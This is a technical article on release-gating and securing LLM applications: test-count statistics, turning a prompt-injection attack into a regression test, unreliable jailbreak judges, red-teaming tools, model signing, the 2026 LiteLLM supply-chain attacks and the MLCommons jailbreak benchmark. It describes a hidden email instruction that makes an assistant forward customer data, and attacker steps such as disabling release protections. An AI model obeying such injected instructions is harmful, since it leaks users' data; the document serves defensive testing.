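For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, both e and d are 0.05. Then ln(20) is 2.996 and 2e² is 0.005, so the team needs 600 tests. If a build passes 96% of them, the team can be 95% confident that its true pass rate is above 91%.

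Suppose the team tests 32 versions and wants the same overall confidence that all 32 results are right. If it fixes the versions before seeing any results, it can divide the allowed error equally among them by replacing d with d/32. The formula then gives 1,293 tests, only about double the earlier number, because the 32 is inside the logarithm.

More tests are needed if developers see each result before they make the next version. There is one possible first version, two possible second versions (one after a pass and one after a fail), four possible third versions, and so on, for a total of just under 2³². Nobody knows in advance which of these the developers will build, so the tests have to be reliable for all of them. Replacing d with d/2³² gives (32 × ln 2 + ln 20) ÷ 0.005, or 5,036 tests. Renggli and colleagues use a stricter d of 0.0001 in the same case and get 6,279, which matches the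 formula.

As a compromise that needs fewer tests, the team can tell developers when a version fails but replace the tests as soon as one passes. Any earlier versions tested on the same set must then have failed, so there is only one possible sequence of earlier results to account for, and 1,293 tests are enough. The drawback is that a set may last for only one or two versions.

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which about half the tests fail, so it requires more tests than necessary for a safety gate, where failures should be rare. The last two columns below come from applying the same reasoning to a stricter gate that accepts no failures.

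| How the team uses the tests | Tests for a 5-point margin | Tests to rule out a 5% failure rate if no failures are allowed | Chance that the no-failure gate accepts a build with a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 600 | 59 | 55% |
| 32 versions fixed in advance | 1,293 | 126 | 28% |
| 32 versions, each shaped by earlier results | 5,036 | 491 | 0.7% |

The no-failure gate needs about a tenth as many tests, but in the adaptive case it would block nearly every build with a 1% failure rate. A team that can't run thousands of tests has to choose between weaker guarantees and many false alarms.

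Tighter margins require more labels. For a margin of 1 point and 99.99% confidence, the basic method needs about 46,000 labels for one version and 157,000 for 32 adaptive ones. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, but they assume a person can label an example in two seconds. That may be enough time to recognise a cat in a photograph, but checking whether a chatbot has described a refund policy correctly takes much longer.

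A team can reduce the labeling by comparing each version with the one before. If the old and new models give the same answer to 90% of the examples, only the other 10% can affect the difference in accuracy, so people need to label only those. About 2,200 labels per version are then enough for a 1-point margin. In a trial on eight successive models from an emotion-recognition competition, 5,509 examples supported a 2-point margin, whereas the basic formula required 44,268. A chatbot's wording changes every time, so a team would have to compare its decisions instead, such as whether it sent an email.

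Even 5,036 tests would not have guaranteed the results of a gate like Maiorano's, because the calculation assumes that developers learn only whether each version passed. Maiorano's team also saw which tests had failed and why, and used this to direct its work. Using these details is a sensible way to improve an application, but it gives developers many more ways to fit the application to the tests. The obvious remedy is to keep a second test set hidden from developers and release only the overall result.

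### Attackers don't choose inputs at random

These numbers hold only if the tests are a random sample of the inputs that matter. If the bank randomly samples 5,036 of last month's emails and its assistant handles every one correctly, the bank has learned a good deal about next month's ordinary emails but very little about attacks, because an attacker may write hundreds of emails, try them on a similar assistant, and send the bank only the one that works.

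Kaur argues more formally that a failure may be confined to a small set of inputs that the tests almost never include but attackers use constantly. Without some assumption that links the tests to real use, a clean result therefore sets no upper limit on how often the deployed system will fail.

Adding published attack prompts helps only partly, because such lists become outdated. Kaur found that prompts in two well-known attack collections resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Most of those queries were ordinary requests, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the collections match real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare them with.

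An adaptive attacker, like the automated one that Deep and colleagues built, is a more realistic test, but its trials must be counted differently. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. How much a trial reveals depends on how well the attack separates weak systems from sound ones. If the attack breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones, one failed attack reduces the odds that the system is weak by a factor of nine. If it breaks 85% of sound systems instead, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5.

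Kaur's percentages are illustrative, so a team would have to measure its own. It could keep an old build with a known weakness and run the attack on it and on the new build. If the attack can't break the old build, its failure on the new one is weak evidence of security.

### Turning an attack into a regression test

When a human tester finds a new attack, the team can add it to the pipeline as a regression test, which checks that a fixed problem hasn't come back. Maiorano's team expanded its test bank with cases from real internal use, failures the gate had caught, and deliberately written attacks.

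Suppose a tester sends the bank's assistant an email with an instruction hidden in a quoted reply, and the assistant forwards a customer's statement to an outside address. The team could turn this into a test as follows:

1. **Save everything that affected the result.** This includes the email, the system prompt, the model version and the assistant's permissions.
2. **Repeat the attack on the same build.** Say it works in 7 of 20 attempts, or 35%.
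3. **Write a check in ordinary code.** The test fails if the assistant tries to send anything to an address outside an approved list, whatever it says in its reply.
4. **Write variants.** These might put the instruction in another language or in an attachment. The team keeps some of them from the developers, so that a fix can't simply block the original wording.
5. **Add a harmless counterpart.** An honest customer who asks for a statement should still get one.
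6. **Confirm that the test fails on the old build,** then fix the problem and run it on the new one.

The attack's success rate in the second step determines how many times to repeat the test. If the attack still worked 35% of the time after the fix, seven clean attempts in a row would be unlikely (0.65⁷ is 4.9%). Ruling out a remaining success rate of 2% with the same confidence would take 149 clean attempts. A team could run the seven-attempt test on every merge and the 149-attempt test overnight.

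The pipeline should also run these tests on a schedule because, as with the retrained fraud model, the application's behaviour can change without a change to its code. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a supplier can update its model, or somebody can edit the documents that an assistant searches. Zhou's framework for testing an assistant in clinical research software includes questions with agreed answers, a collection of attack prompts, and a dashboard that tracks results across versions.

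A team should report regression test results separately from its estimated failure rate. Regression tests are drawn from past failures, not sampled at random, so passing all of them does not put an upper limit on how often new attacks will succeed.

### When a model marks the answers

Code can check whether the assistant sent an email, but not whether a reply gives dangerous medical advice. Most teams can't have people read every answer, so they use a model-based judge, whose mistakes then affect the measured attack success rate.

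*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, and 84% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general-purpose chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. At those rates, a set of answers containing 100 harmful ones would get about 117 flags from the classifier and about 7 from the weakest chat model. Adding harmless text around a harmful answer changed the chat models' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time, and sometimes a single sentence of refusal at the start was enough.

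Judges can also flag too many harmless answers as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful (the paper attaches the two percentages to the wrong counts). Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. On some topics the judges were nearly unanimous but wrong, so agreement between judges does not guarantee that a label is correct.

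"Coin flip" overstates how unreliable judges are in everyday use. The first judge had flagged all the labelled answers, correctly or not, so they exclude the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. The result matters most for attacks that make thousands of attempts and stop at the first flag, since even a small false alarm rate will eventually produce a false success. Collecting several flagged answers before declaring success makes this less likely.

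In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem in garak, an open-source tool that sends known attacks to a language model. They used a general-purpose model to regrade the same answers to the same attacks, in place of garak's own graders, most of which look for set words or patterns. The two sets of grades differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Choosing graders with the help of a third model raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, but that model also supplied most of the grades treated as correct when measuring accuracy.

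A gate should use fixed checks wherever it can. For example, a tester can plant a fake password in the system prompt and search the replies for it, or read the log of the assistant's actions. Where a test needs an automated judge, people should check the judge by labeling a sample of the application's own answers, including some that the judge passed. A team that changes its judge needs to regrade the previous build's answers, or it may mistake a change in grading for a regression.

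### Open tools for running the tests

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* is one of three free tools that cover much of this work. Erick Galinkin co-wrote both the 2020 proposal and the 2024 paper that introduced garak. Now at version 0.18.0, the tool has more than 190 probes, each of which sends prompts designed to cause a particular failure. It can test a bare model or a complete application, and by default it requests five answers to each prompt.

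garak's *Reporting* describes a measure called hit@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An attack that works once in every five attempts has a success rate of 20%, but its hit@5 is 100%. This suits security better than a plain average, because an attacker can usually try again. The tool also gives confidence intervals once there are at least 30 results. These allow for mistakes by the grader if its error rates are known, and otherwise assume that it makes none. Some of those error rates are now available through garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*.

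Microsoft's *PyRIT* is better suited to attacks that develop over a conversation. It can disguise prompts through translation or encoding, and it has a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a library for building custom attacks. Microsoft engineer vsriramdas (April 2026) wrote in *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* that PyRIT supplied the components of a pipeline but no pass-or-fail decision. The post describes a wrapper that reads thresholds and custom attack prompts from a configuration file, runs the attacks, and returns a pass or fail that any CI service can read. It recommends quick scans during development and full scans when a senior engineer thinks a change justifies them.

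The example thresholds allow no critical findings and up to three serious ones, and require the application to resist more than 70% of attacks. They are only placeholders, but a team that copied them could release an assistant even if more than a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a general framework for evaluating language models. A developer writes a task as a set of inputs, a procedure for answering them and a scorer, then runs it from the command line. The institute also provides more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

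| Tool | Best suited to | What the team still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Regular scans for known weaknesses | Check the graders on its own application and set a pass mark |
| PyRIT | Long or disguised attacks, and exploration by human testers | Choose the attacks and set a pass mark |
| Inspect | A team's own regression tests, including tests of agents | Write the tasks and scorers, or adapt existing ones |

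The bank could run garak every night, use PyRIT before major releases, and keep its regression tests in Inspect. It should keep each tool at a fixed version, because an update can change the attacks or the graders, and therefore the score, even when the application hasn't changed. garak's relative grades compare a system with others that NVIDIA has tested recently, so an assistant's grade could fall because other models improved.

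The tools are also third-party software that a team runs inside its pipeline, often with access to the keys for its models. PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, has no provenance record for the current release of garak or PyRIT, so a team that installs them from there can't use such a record to verify who built the files or from what code.

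## Model signing and the 2026 LiteLLM compromises

A test result applies only to the files that the pipeline tested. If somebody replaces the bank's fraud model after it passes the gate, or adds malicious code to a library that the pipeline installs, the report still shows a pass. Other checks test whether a file matches a record of what it should be, which requires no judgement about the file's behaviour.

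### Signing a model, step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, publishes a specification for signing models. Suppose the bank's fraud model is a folder with a file of weights, a list of features and a configuration file. The bank would sign and check it like this:

1. **Hash every file.** A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one.
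2. **List the file names and hashes** in a manifest.
3. **Sign the manifest.** The signer uses a private key to compute a signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. The signature goes in a separate file, so the weights don't change.
4. **Verify before loading.** The deployment step checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. Verification fails if a file has changed, gone missing or appeared from nowhere.

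Publishing the hashes on a download page would be simpler than signing them, but an attacker who can replace the model there can usually replace the hashes too. Signing the whole list also stops an attacker from combining last year's weights with this year's feature list, even though each file would pass a check on its own.

The bank has to decide in advance whose signature it will accept, because an attacker can sign a tampered model with a new key and the signature will be valid. For the same reason, the *Docker Image Security Guide* for LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to language models, tells users to check for one exact identity rather than a loose pattern.

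Private keys can leak, so some projects now sign without storing one. Sigstore, a free public service, confirms the signer's identity, issues a certificate that expires within minutes, and records the signature in a public log. The identity can be a person's email address or a particular release workflow.

A signature can also enforce the release gate. If the pipeline signs a model only after it passes the gate, and the servers accept only signed models, nobody can deploy an untested model by mistake. LiteLLM's guide describes a similar setup for containers, where a controller rejects any image without the expected signature.

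NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue in March 2025. Hugging Face does not require uploaders to sign their models, so a team that downloads from there will often have no signature to verify.

### Where a model came from and what is in it

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), also from OpenSSF, defines a format for provenance and grades how far users can trust it. A provenance statement contains the hash of the finished file, the platform that built it, the instructions the platform followed and the source it started from. Level 1 requires only that the statement exists. At level 2 a hosted build service must sign it, and at level 3 the service must also keep the signing key away from the build steps, so that a compromised step can't forge the statement.

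The statement is useful only if somebody checks it against an expectation. The bank might require every model to come from the bank's own training workflow and code repository. A model that an employee trained on a laptop would then fail the check, even if its weights were harmless.

A model's provenance is harder to check independently than a program's. Rebuilding a program from its source sometimes produces an identical file, but training the same model twice often produces slightly different weights, so the bank has to trust the platform that recorded the training run.

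A bill of materials answers a different need, which is to find every affected system when a component turns out to be bad. An inventory for the bank's email assistant and fraud model might include these entries:

| Entry | What to record | When the bank would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Source, dates covered, hash | Investigators discover that one month's fraud labels were wrong |
| Base model | Publisher, version, hash | Researchers find a backdoor in a model that the bank fine-tuned |
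| Package | Name, exact version, hash, and the package that required it | A registry withdraws a malicious release |

The inventory should include indirect dependencies and record which package required each one, because teams often install software they didn't choose. After its first compromise, LiteLLM warned that users could have received the malicious version through an agent framework that depended on LiteLLM. A team that had installed it this way but listed only direct dependencies would not have found LiteLLM in its inventory and could have wrongly concluded that it was unaffected.

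The inventory has to be complete to be useful, and Erfan and colleagues found large gaps in most of the inventories they generated for public models. An inventory of the application would also miss the tools that build and scan it, and the first LiteLLM attack began in those tools.

### Model files that run code

Loading some model files can run malicious code. PyTorch, a popular library for training neural networks, has long stored weights in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is in effect a short program for rebuilding the saved object, and it can call a Python function by name with arguments supplied in the file. This helps recreate unusual objects, but it also lets an attacker run system commands when the file is loaded.

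Hugging Face's Safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only raw numbers and a description of their layout. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default permits only an approved set of functions when loading a file of weights. Neither measure helps if the user agrees to run Python code that comes with a model, or if the weights themselves contain a backdoor.

Kellas and colleagues reported in 2025 that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. They built a safer loader, PickleBall, which analyses a model's library to work out which functions a harmless file should need. In their tests, it blocked every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. Its failure to load the rest would have given an engineer good reason to switch it off.

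Hugging Face scans uploads with antivirus software and with tools that inspect the functions a pickle file would call, without running the file. In April 2025 it reported that one of these tools, from the security company Protect AI, had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Nobody has confirmed that each of these warnings was an attack. JFrog, which was promoting a competing scanner, said in March 2025 that its method removed more than 96% of the false alarms raised by existing scanners. That figure doesn't show what share of all warnings are false.

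Scanners also miss attacks. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face whose pickle files were broken. The scanner failed on the damaged part and didn't flag the files. But the instructions in a pickle run in order, so the hostile code at the start would run before the loader reached the damage. A gate should reject any file that its scanner can't read. Better still, a team can accept only safetensors and convert older files on an isolated machine that stores no passwords.

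### March 2026: an attack through a security scanner

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library and gateway that lets an application call more than 100 model services in a single format. The gateway stores the keys to those services, so an attacker who breaks into one server may get all the keys. Attackers compromised LiteLLM's releases twice in 2026.

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build automation in late February and stole a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

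The attackers also tampered with the add-on that teams use to run Trivy in GitHub's CI service. Teams usually request such add-ons by version tag, a label that the add-on's owner can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to hostile code, so a pipeline that requested one of those tags would run it even though nobody had edited the pipeline's configuration. The real scan still ran afterward, so the results looked normal.

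LiteLLM's pipeline installed the Trivy scanner without pinning its version. LiteLLM's CEO and CTO explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. They believe the compromised scanner read those credentials, which it did not need for scanning.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes this as a direct upload that bypassed the official release workflow. The public source code stayed clean, and so did the official Docker image, because LiteLLM built it from a list of fixed package versions.

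LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, a figure that news reports have repeated. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more believable because PyPI ran the quarantine and did not receive the first report until 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. The download count also supports the longer figure. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or 68,000 times in 40 minutes, yet PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 152 minutes, the usual rate would give about 258,000 installations, of which 119,000 is 46%. PyPI concludes from this kind of calculation that 40–50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest.

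FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that somebody with control of the maintainer's account closed the public discussion on GitHub and that hundreds of bots flooded it with spam. The attackers did not control PyPI's own form for reporting malware, which received 13 reports.

Nobody knows how many organisations lost credentials. In August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected more than 2,500 organisations and 430,000 CI pipelines, but these are not confirmed thefts. Despite its title, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (SC Media, 2026) reports CloudSEK's warning that the numbers are a reconstruction of exposure and need independent verification. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026)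 likewise says that the releases "may have exposed" credentials. The estimate includes more than three pipelines for every download that PyPI counted, and presumably covers pipelines that received a copy from a cache or could have been reached with credentials stolen elsewhere.

### What LiteLLM changed, and what it did not

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process within about a week. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists security scans in isolated environments, separate repositories for testing and releasing, and signatures on Docker images. LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI recognises a particular release workflow and gives it a short-lived credential, so the project stores no PyPI password.

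These changes closed the route that the attackers had used in March, but did not remove powerful long-lived credentials from the rest of the company. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for agents that propose code changes. Jensen and Wang, LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers, write in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026) that staff quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

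Aqua had made a similar mistake in March, when it replaced most but not all of its exposed credentials, which let the attackers regain access. Both teams knew about the leak, but neither confirmed that the old credentials had stopped working. A team can check this in seconds by trying to log in with the old key, and should keep the incident open until that login fails.

### October 2026: an attack through the official pipeline

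On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the Agent Platform. The platform held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, although the agents needed only enough access to propose changes. The token gave the attacker control of every repository. GitHub treats such a token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it did not require a second factor before sensitive changes.

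The attacker then ran workflows on temporary branches to collect other secrets, including two engineers' tokens. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker deleted the records of these runs within minutes. Both that article and Zanki's *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran* (2026) place the runs 11 days before the malicious release.

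On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release pipeline take its code from a lookalike repository, whose owner's name differed from the real one by a single hyphen. The attacker couldn't get the change approved under the release repository's strict rules, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and make the change.

Normally, an authorised engineer had to start a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

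LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0. The package reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, and LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined it at 13:23, but the last Docker images stayed available until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that registry.

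Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, points out that this includes automatic copies by mirrors and caches, so the number of infected machines was probably lower. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. But someone was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, so a company that waited until the next morning to replace its keys may have been too late.

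The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Python's package installer is a Python program, so using it to install a clean version would have run the malware again. Users therefore had to delete the malicious files first, then reinstall LiteLLM and replace every credential the machine could reach.

### Which defences would have worked

The table considers each defence as it might have operated at LiteLLM and at the companies that use it.

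| Defence | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Yes, if LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to exact code. Users who pinned an older LiteLLM were safe | Could not protect LiteLLM, but users who pinned an older version were safe |
| Short-lived credentials | Probably, because there would have been no stored PyPI credential to steal | Already in use for PyPI. Would probably have worked if LiteLLM had also used them internally |
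| Isolated scanner | Yes | No, because the attacker did not use the scanner |
| Two-person release approval | No, because the upload bypassed the release workflow | No, because the attacker held two engineers' tokens and an owner's |
| Signatures | Only if official packages had carried them and users had rejected packages without one | No, because the official pipeline signed the malicious release |

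A version pin has to identify a file's contents. A version label is too weak because its owner, or an attacker, can point it at different code, as happened with the Trivy tags. Aqua now recommends that teams pin add-ons to a commit hash, which changes whenever the code does. It also warns against relying on GitHub's "Immutable" badge, which appeared beside the poisoned tags.

Python packages have a similar weakness. Until this summer, an attacker with a project's credentials could add a new file to an old release, and a user who had pinned only the version number might have installed it. In July, PyPI announced that it would reject new files for releases more than 14 days old (quoted in Willison, 2026). A lock file, which lists the hash of every package, protects against this without depending on the registry. PyPI notes that the common `pip freeze` command doesn't produce one, because it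 records version numbers without hashes.

Pinned software still needs updates. PyPI suggests delaying them with a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases newer than a set age, such as three days. Registries removed both malicious LiteLLM releases within three hours, so even a one-day cooldown would have avoided them. If everyone waited, fewer users would notice a bad release early, but security researchers scan new packages without deploying them.

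A cooldown on new releases is a problem when one of them fixes a serious flaw. After the October attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.106.2 or earlier. It was also due to disclose a vulnerability on 27 October and had so far given the fix only to enterprise customers. A public user who pinned the old version and forgot about it would have avoided the malware but remained vulnerable to the other flaw. Cooldowns therefore need an exception for security updates, which some update tools already make by default.

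In March, the attackers could steal a PyPI credential from one step and use it later from their own computer. Trusted Publishing prevents this by using short-lived credentials. It would not have been enough by itself, because a compromised scanner that shared an environment with the publishing step might have requested a fresh credential from PyPI and used it immediately.

LiteLLM had Trusted Publishing by October, but it did not stop the attacker, who controlled the release workflow that PyPI trusted. The attack depended on the master key, which still worked after 136 days, and the owner's GitHub token, which still worked 11 days after its theft. If the master key had expired after a month, the attacker would have needed another way in. If the platform had used a token that could only propose changes to one repository, the attacker could not have used it to switch off the release rules.

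Isolating scanners deals most directly with the cause of the March attack. If LiteLLM had run the same malicious Trivy in an environment with no publishing credentials, the attackers would have gained little. Aqua's commercial product escaped the attack partly because Aqua builds it in a separate system with separate secrets. Aqua also adopts new versions of open-source Trivy for that product only after a delay and a security review.

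The same rule applies to every tool in the pipeline, including those that test models. If the bank runs garak every night, the job should have a key with a spending limit for a test copy of the assistant, and no access to customer data or releases. A malicious update to garak could then waste some money and falsify a report, but it couldn't publish a new version of the assistant.

LiteLLM had isolated its scans by October, but other jobs still had access to valuable secrets, and workflows run from the attacker's temporary branches could read them. A pipeline should release its secrets only to reviewed code on protected branches. An experimental agent platform needs the same isolation as a scanner.

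The October attacker satisfied the relaxed two-person approval rule without involving a second person. Requiring approval from two accounts protects against the theft of one, but this attacker got both in the same break-in. The earlier rule was stronger because one approval had to come from a device in the office. However, Jensen and Wang point out that an attacker with the owner's token could have switched that rule off as well.

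The approval rules still helped, because they forced the attacker to disable a protection openly. The Hacker News' timeline places this between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, at least half an hour before the release. An alert to somebody outside the GitHub organisation, along with an automatic hold on releases whenever a protection changes, might have stopped the attack. Preventing any single account from removing the second approval would help even more. An owner who needs to remove it in an emergency could ask another owner to confirm the change with a hardware key.

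LiteLLM signed only its Docker images, starting with version 1.83.0, which it released after the March attack. Trusted Publishing can also attach an attestation, a signed record of the publishing workflow, to a Python package. If LiteLLM's packages had carried attestations in March and users had required them, the direct upload would have failed verification. But LiteLLM had never supplied attestations and users did not require them, so few would have noticed that one was missing.

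Checking signatures could have helped with the Trivy tags. GitHub had signed the original commits when the maintainers merged them on its website, and the attackers' replacements were unsigned. The attackers copied the original authors' names and dates, so a person skimming the history could easily have missed the change, but a program that required signatures would have rejected the replacements.

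The October images had valid signatures because the real pipeline signed them. A signature proves that someone with access to a particular key or workflow approved those exact bytes, but not that this person was honest, had read the code, or was the employee whose account they used. If a developer unknowingly trains a backdoored model and signs it, the signature is equally valid.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and told users to trust the old one only on images published before the malicious release. Since 15 November it has signed releases through Sigstore without a stored key, so an attacker can't copy one and use it months later. Sigstore's public log also makes it easier to spot signatures that LiteLLM didn't expect. This system would not have stopped the October attack, because its certificates identify LiteLLM's release workflow, and an attacker who controlled that workflow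 would have received one.

### Comparing the package with its source

In both attacks, the malicious packages contained code that was missing from LiteLLM's official repository, a difference that a program could have detected. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an analysis from Mozilla.ai, treats such mismatches as a warning sign. After March, LiteLLM checked for them by comparing 20 earlier PyPI releases with the corresponding source code, and found that all of them matched.

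Before every release, a team could make this comparison on a second system with different administrators and no publishing credentials. That system would build the package from the official source and compare it with the package awaiting release. The team would hold the release if it found an unexplained file. Builds often differ in harmless ways, such as timestamps, so the team would first have to make them repeatable or list the differences it accepts.

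SLSA provenance might have caught the October release with less work, because the code came from the wrong repository. Dholakia had listed provenance among LiteLLM's future plans in the spring. A check would have failed if the provenance listed the lookalike repository and users required the real one. However, even at level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort to list everything a build downloads, so the lookalike might not have appeared. The pipeline's owner would need to make the source repository one of the recorded instructions for the build.

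An attacker with the owner's token could have passed both checks by putting the malicious code in the official repository. The code would then have been visible to anyone who looked, including researchers who watch popular projects for malicious code. The October attacker instead left the official source for version 1.107.0 clean.

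## The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark and comparison between systems

Signatures and provenance can show that two teams tested the same files, but not that they ran the same test. Gupta and Galinkin wanted standards that would let people compare one implementation with another. MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that builds shared AI benchmarks, has made a large attempt at such a standard for jailbreaks. Its AILuminate safety benchmark measures how often a language model gives harmful answers to plainly worded requests, and a companion benchmark repeats the measurement with jailbreaks.

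### What version 1.0 measured

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's first complete release, from October 2026. The team includes people from Qualcomm, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and several universities.

MLCommons tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. It ranked the chat models in one hosting company's catalogue by monthly Hugging Face downloads and selected at most one per developer in each of two size classes. Three smaller models (from Google, Liquid AI and Alibaba) and five larger ones (from DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) completed the tests. This fixed rule makes it harder to pick flattering or embarrassing examples, which matters because Google's staff help build the benchmark and Google's models are in it. The rule also excludes closed models, which most of the teams that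 Pan and colleagues interviewed rely on.

The 264 requests come from a public practice set of about 12,000. They cover eleven hazards, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, hate, privacy and self-harm, with 24 requests for each. The team ran the practice set through 12 models and kept requests that at least two models answered unsafely, giving priority to those that most models handled safely. Two people then made the final selection, favouring short, clear requests.

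The team chose the attacks using version 0.7 of a classification that MLCommons (2026) had published in February. It sorts jailbreaks by how they work, so that developers can state which kinds their benchmark covers. The team took twelve known attacks from research papers, practitioners and community submissions, covering all eight categories. It tried different settings for each attack on three models and kept the most successful. It dropped one attack because of problems with the automated judge, leaving one category without results. Each test is a single message, so the benchmark does not cover attacks that develop over a conversation or target an agent's tools.

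The judge gives every answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it provides. A 2 on either score makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it is unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only the practical help score counts.

Overall, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. The table shows five of the eleven hazards.

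| Hazard | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |

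Each system also gets one of five grades. "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less, and the other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference model. "Good" means an unsafe rate between half and one and a half times the reference model's. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports the results of an earlier release, in which "Good" meant giving unsafe answers to between 7.7% and 23.1% of the requests.

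### The resilience gap

The earlier release, version 0.5, introduced the benchmark's main measure in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define it as follows:

resilience gap = safe-answer rate in normal use − safe-answer rate under attack

"Normal use" here means harmful requests in plain words, not the everyday questions that make up most chatbot use. Version 1.0 keeps this definition. Its safe-answer rates were 88.92% and 81.35%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

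Version 0.5 of the benchmark tested 39 text models without naming them. Under attack, the safe-answer rate fell on average from 79.89% to 60.07%. Every model scored worse, and 35 of the 39 dropped by at least one grade.

The two releases used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the fall from 19.8 to 7.57 does not show that models became safer in a year. In version 1.0, the three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier result. The overall average was 7.57, so the five larger models must have averaged roughly zero. The difference between the size classes also depends heavily on the cut-off, which is 31 billion parameters. Gemma 4 31B, which had a negative gap, counts as large. If it counted as small, the smaller models' average would drop to about 16 points or less.

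Goel and colleagues suggest that organisations set a maximum gap for each hazard before release and use the benchmark as a gate in CI. Checking only the gap would lead to bad decisions. Suppose one model gives unsafe answers to 40% of requests with or without an attack, while another goes from 2% to 10% under attack. The first model's gap is zero and the second's is 8 points, but the second is much safer in both conditions. The gate should limit the unsafe rate under attack, and teams can use the gap to investigate the cause of unsafe answers.

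### When two success rates are comparable

An attack success rate of 65% is plainly a bigger number than 40%, but it may not mean that one system is weaker or one attack stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper from Microsoft, give two conditions that together justify such a conclusion:

- **Conceptual coherence:** the quantities that the two rates estimate must be comparable. Three-year survival on one drug and two-year survival on another are not, however many patients take part.
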